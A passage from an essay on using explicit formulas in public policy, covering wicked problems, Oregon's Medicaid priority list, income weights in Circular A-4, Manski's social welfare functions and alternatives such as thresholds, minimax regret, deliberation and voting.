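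The design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber doubted that planners could state some problems before solving them. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they called problems such as poverty and street crime "wicked", unlike "tame" ones such as a chess puzzle. Someone who thinks people are poor because they lack skills will describe poverty as a problem of schooling, while someone who blames low wages will describe a problem of the labour market, and each description already points to a solution. Planners also can't practise on a wicked problem, since a city can't build a motorway just to see what happens. They also have no rule for deciding when the problem is solved.

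If Rittel and Webber are right, planners will keep discovering options and effects they needed to know about when they wrote the formula. This is a strong objection to a permanent formula, but a weaker one to a provisional formula. Rittel and Webber wanted planning to proceed by argument, with people's understanding of the problem changing as they argue, and a published score can be part of that argument. Many public decisions are also fairly tame, such as which of two equally safe vaccines to buy.

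A formula may also force people to settle a disagreement they could have left alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), observed that people often agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. One citizen may want to protect a rare bird because God made it, and another because farmers need it to eat insects. They can pass a law protecting the bird, but they might never do so if they first had to agree on how much it is worth.

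One of Sunstein's examples is itself a kind of formula, the table of prison terms that the US Sentencing Commission had to write in the 1980s. The commission's members disagreed about whether punishment should deter crime or give offenders what they deserve. They agreed on the numbers without settling that question, by basing much of the table on the sentences that judges had been passing.

Publishing numbers like these gives critics something specific to challenge, but the numbers can still be hard to change. In 1986 Congress set the same minimum sentence for five grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder, and the commission built this 100-to-1 ratio into its table. Most of the people sentenced for crack were Black. By 1995 the commission itself wanted to abandon the ratio, but Congress didn't lower it until 2010, when it set the ratio at 18 to 1.

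A score can also take the place of reasons. A patient whose doctor says an operation probably won't help her can ask why and get a second opinion. But if an official tells her that the operation ranks 600th, she has to dispute a calculation. The official could explain every number behind the ranking, but he has less need to if the ranking alone ends the conversation.

### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to rank most of medicine with one formula. In 1987 its legislature ended coverage of most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. That December a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, Coby Howard, died while his family was raising money for a bone-marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, a doctor who presided over the state senate, argued that Oregon already rationed care by leaving many poor people without insurance. A 1989 law aimed to cover everyone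 below the poverty line, but only for the treatments that mattered most. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to pay but could not change the order.

The commission's first formula was

priority = cost / (improvement in quality of life × years the improvement lasts),

with low numbers at the top of the list. It measured quality of life on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the QALY, using a telephone survey of about 1,000 Oregonians. In May 1990 a computer ranked some 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments. The table uses figures that the physician David Hadorn published in 1991.

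| Treatment | Improvement | Years | Cost | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $118 |
| Splint for a painful jaw joint | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | $123 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 |

With unrounded figures, treating the tooth ranked just ahead of treating an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the woman. The jaw splint ranked just ahead of the appendix operation, which also saves lives. Many people thought these results were absurd, and the commission withdrew the ranking.

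The formula would produce similar results even with perfect data, although some analysts blamed bad data and $38 does look very cheap for capping a tooth. For the price of one operation for ectopic pregnancy, the state could cap about 105 teeth. Each cap yields 0.08 × 4 = 0.32 units of benefit, so together they yield about 34, as much as the operation. Anyone who would save the woman without hesitation thinks that small benefits to many people don't add up in this way. Hadorn attributed the protests to a "rule of rescue", the perceived duty to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger.

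For its second attempt, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories first. Treatments that prevent death and restore full health came at the top, followed by maternity care. Within each category, the commissioners ordered treatments mainly by expected benefit and gave cost a much smaller role. They then moved many treatments by hand when their positions looked wrong. The February 1991 list had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

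Oregon needed federal permission to use the list, and in August 1992 the federal government refused. It objected that the survey answers undervalued life with a disability, which could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the survey numbers and won approval in 1993. The plan began in February 1994 and covered 565 of 696 treatments. The state had given up its original formula, but it kept a public list, a funding line and the division of labour between the commission and the legislature. Under a 2022 agreement with the federal government, from 2027 Oregon must stop using the list to decide Medicaid coverage.

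Publishing the list worked as supporters of formulas would hope, because people noticed the ranking of ectopic pregnancy before it affected any patient. In 1987, by contrast, the legislature had cut transplants without comparing them with everything else it paid for. But the later list fits the critics' description, because a treatment's exact line number depended partly on commissioners moving it until its position seemed right. The numbers therefore looked more precise than the judgments behind them.

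The list also applied mainly to poor people, who had little part in writing it. The commission drew on 47 community meetings about health values, but most attendees worked in health care. Poor Oregonians did gain from the plan as a whole, because many got insurance for the first time. The political scientist Jonathan Oberlander and his colleagues found in 2001 that the list itself had saved very little money. Once the public could see which treatments fell below the line, politicians found it hard to move the line up.

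### What a poor household's dollar is worth

Traditional cost-benefit analysis gives every dollar the same weight, whoever gains or loses it, so it puts a higher value on what rich people want because they can pay more for it. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, discusses a review of research on crime which acknowledges that using such an analysis would move police from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one, where residents can pay more for safety.

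The 2023 version of Circular A-4 let agencies correct for this. An agency could multiply each group's gains and losses by

weight = (median income / group's income)^1.4.

The weights used 1.4 for η, the elasticity in the Ramsey rule that measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At that value, a dollar counts about 2.6 times as much for a household with half the median income as for one at the median, and about 0.38 times as much for a household with twice the median. The weights were optional, and an agency that used them also had to show the unweighted result.

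Suppose a rule brings $60 million to households with half the median income and costs households with twice the median $100 million.

| Elasticity | Weighted benefit (millions) | Weighted cost (millions) | Net result (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | $60 | $100 | −$40 |
| 0.37 | $77 | $77 | $0 |
| 1 | $120 | $50 | +$70 |
| 1.4 | $158 | $38 | +$120 |

The economists in the discounting survey disagreed widely about the elasticity. But the rule passes at any elasticity above 0.37, so most of them could support it without agreeing on a number. Leaving out the weights amounts to setting the elasticity to zero, and few of them would defend that as a description of how much good a dollar does.

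Agencies also depart from counting every dollar equally when they value everyone's life the same. Suppose a woman with half the median income would pay half as much as the median person for the same reduction in risk. By using the median person's figure for everybody, agencies in effect give her dollars double weight, but only when they regulate safety. The income weights would have made this kind of adjustment explicit and applied it more widely.

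Opponents of weights often reply that taxes and benefits redistribute money more cheaply than regulation does. If the government could collect $100 million from richer households and deliver $80 million to poorer ones, the poor would gain more than the rule's $60 million. This is a good argument when Congress is likely to pass the transfer. Manski calls such redistribution fictional, because economists often cite the possibility of compensating the losers when nobody plans to compensate them.

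Specialists disagreed about the weights from the start. McKenney (2023), in *Updating Circular A-4*, argued that they could make regulation more rational and fairer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the revision among notable efforts to bring official guidance closer to normative economics. But most of the experts whom the government asked to review the draft thought the changes on distribution, discounting and scope were ill-advised, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, written by one of those reviewers.

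The revised Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In February 2025, on President Trump's orders, OMB withdrew it and reinstated the 2003 version, which calls for a description of who gains and loses but has no income weights. The 2003 version appears to have remained in force, since the White House guidance on carbon, still listed in July 2026, relies on it. OMB was slower to act on Circular A-94, which covers federal spending. Robinson (2025) noted in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that its similar 2023 revision was still in place.

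The income weights disappeared with the administration that introduced them, so they did not make a compromise permanent. Congress had never voted on them, so a new president could remove them without its approval. Their opponents knew exactly what to remove because the number was public. The equal weights that replaced them also favour some people over others, but officials can apply them without writing down a number.

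OMB left some values out of its 2023 formula. It told agencies that they couldn't fully measure dignity, civil rights or justice by what people would pay for them. When a benefit has no dollar value, an agency can calculate how much it would have to be worth for the rule to break even. In OMB's example, a pollution rule costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths worth $190 million. It may also spare 100,000 people two days of illness each. To cover the remaining $10 million, a day without illness must be worth $50 if the rule prevents all of those days, or $500 if it prevents only a tenth of them. Readers can then judge whether the benefit is worth that much.

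### The general Welfare

Manski's title comes from the US Constitution, which twice names "the general Welfare" as something the government should promote or provide for. Manski points out that neither the Constitution nor Congress nor the Supreme Court has made clear what the phrase means, so economists who evaluate policies have to guess at a social welfare function. He worries that they sometimes choose one because it supports a policy they already favour.

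He thinks precise functions would at least improve arguments about equity, which people use to mean goals that can conflict. If a drug works better for one group of patients than another, doctors can treat both groups at the same rate or aim for equal health, but they can't do both. Equality between groups also differs from equality between persons. Two races can have the same range of opportunities while some members of each race have far better ones than others.

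Another of his examples concerns a new treatment that is free but scarce. In a simplified version, a lottery gives it to a fraction φ of the population, and offering it to a person raises her well-being by 1 unit on average. People also dislike unequal access, which is greatest when half of them can have the treatment. Offering it changes social welfare by

φ − β × φ × (1 − φ),

where β measures how much people dislike unequal access. If there is enough for half the population, the change is 0.5 − 0.25β. With β = 1, offering the treatment is an improvement. With β = 3, society does better to give it to nobody, unless there is enough for more than two-thirds of the population. Someone who supports equal access may be surprised to learn that her view can require this. She can accept the result, lower her β, or decide that she meant something else by equal access.

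The calculation doesn't determine which β society should use. Manski writes that "No external social planner exists in a democracy", and that a political process need not maximize any function. If economists asked citizens how to combine their preferences, the citizens would disagree about that too, and somebody would need a second function to combine their answers. Carissimo and Korecki describe the same regress for anyone who tries to choose an objective by optimizing.

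In an interview for the Institute for Policy Research's *What Does America Owe Its Citizens?*, Manski compared economists to engineers, who find the best way to reach goals that society has chosen. The comparison rightly gives economists a limited role, but an engineer's client usually knows what she wants built. If Manski is right that nobody has defined the general welfare, economists influence the debate just by choosing which functions to study. They can reduce this influence by studying several and showing where the results differ.

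AI systems also raise the question of whose goals to pursue. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes into account its effects on everyone else. A system that maximizes a company's sales may do exactly what the company wants while harming people who never agreed to its use. Better engineering can make the system follow its objective more closely but can't settle how much those people's interests should count. Korinek and Balwit therefore treat social alignment as a problem for public institutions as well as for engineers.

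### What the alternatives still have to specify

People who don't want a formula to decide can turn to other methods, but each of these leaves some choices open.

| Method | What somebody still has to specify |
|---|---|
| Rights as constraints | Which rights, what happens when they conflict, and how to choose among the permitted plans |
| Minimum thresholds | What to measure, how high to set the minimum, and what to do if no plan reaches it |
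| Several published functions | Which functions to include, and what to do when they disagree |
| Deliberation | Who takes part, when it ends, and what happens without agreement |
| Voting | Who may vote, on which options, and under which rule |

A right can rule out a plan however well it scores. The federal government enforced a limit of this kind when it rejected Oregon's list, and OMB told agencies not to count fewer years of life saved just because the people saved had disabilities. But constraints don't help choose among the plans they allow. Laufer and colleagues compare a bus company that maximizes profit, subject to a required level of service in poor neighbourhoods, with a public agency that maximizes access within its budget. The company has no reason to exceed the minimum, even if serving another thousand people would cost it very little. Rights can also conflict, as when a city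 has to take somebody's land to provide clean water. Manski complains that philosophers who give rights priority over consequences rarely specify which right comes first.

Minimum thresholds protect the worst-off without requiring a complete ranking. In the valley, a minimum of 40 rules out the dam, which leaves the anglers at 20, and allows both mixed use and the park. With a minimum of 60, every plan fails. The government might then choose the dam, because it leaves the fewest groups below 60. Or it might choose mixed use, because the groups' combined shortfall is smallest, at 25 points compared with 30 for the park and 40 for the dam.

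A government could also publish the results under several functions, perhaps including one that ranks policies by how the median person fares. Manski and Mullahy (2025) consider such functions for health care in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* Suppose one treatment gives four patients an extra year of life each and a fifth patient 16 years, while another gives all five patients three years. The first has the higher average gain, at four years against three, but the median patient gains only one year from it and three from the second.

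When the functions rank the plans differently, one option is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret. The regret of a plan under a given function is how far it falls short of the best plan under that function. Manski describes how he and two colleagues used this rule for climate policy, with discount rates from 1 to 7 per cent. The next table applies it to the valley, using the equally good level of well-being for each value of the priority parameter γ.

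| Priority parameter γ | Regret of the dam | Regret of mixed use | Regret of the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Without limit | 30.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

If γ can be anything from 0 to 3, the park is the safest choice, because its regret never exceeds 1.7. If the government also includes the view of people who care only about the worst-off, the park's maximum regret rises to 10 and mixed use becomes the safest choice, with a maximum of 8.3. The result is the same whether half the valley or one person holds this view, which Manski acknowledges is a weakness. Somebody therefore has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

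Deliberation can change the options and the weights, which no fixed formula can do. It suits wicked problems because people can revise their description of the problem as they talk. Its results depend heavily on who attends, as Oregon's community meetings showed, and people with jobs and small children often can't attend evening meetings. Gaus's Open Society would reduce the need for joint decisions, since people could follow different ideals under shared rules, but some choices, such as whether to dam a river, would still have to be made jointly.

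A society can instead vote on contested goals. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner, and a majority can outvote the same minority every year. But a vote gives the decision an authority that no planner's calculation has, and the losers can campaign to reverse it. Citizens can also vote on a formula. A parliament could adopt income weights by law, publish the results under other weights and set a date to vote again. A new government would then need a parliamentary majority to remove the weights, though it could get one more easily than a minority that keeps losing votes could get weights that favour it.
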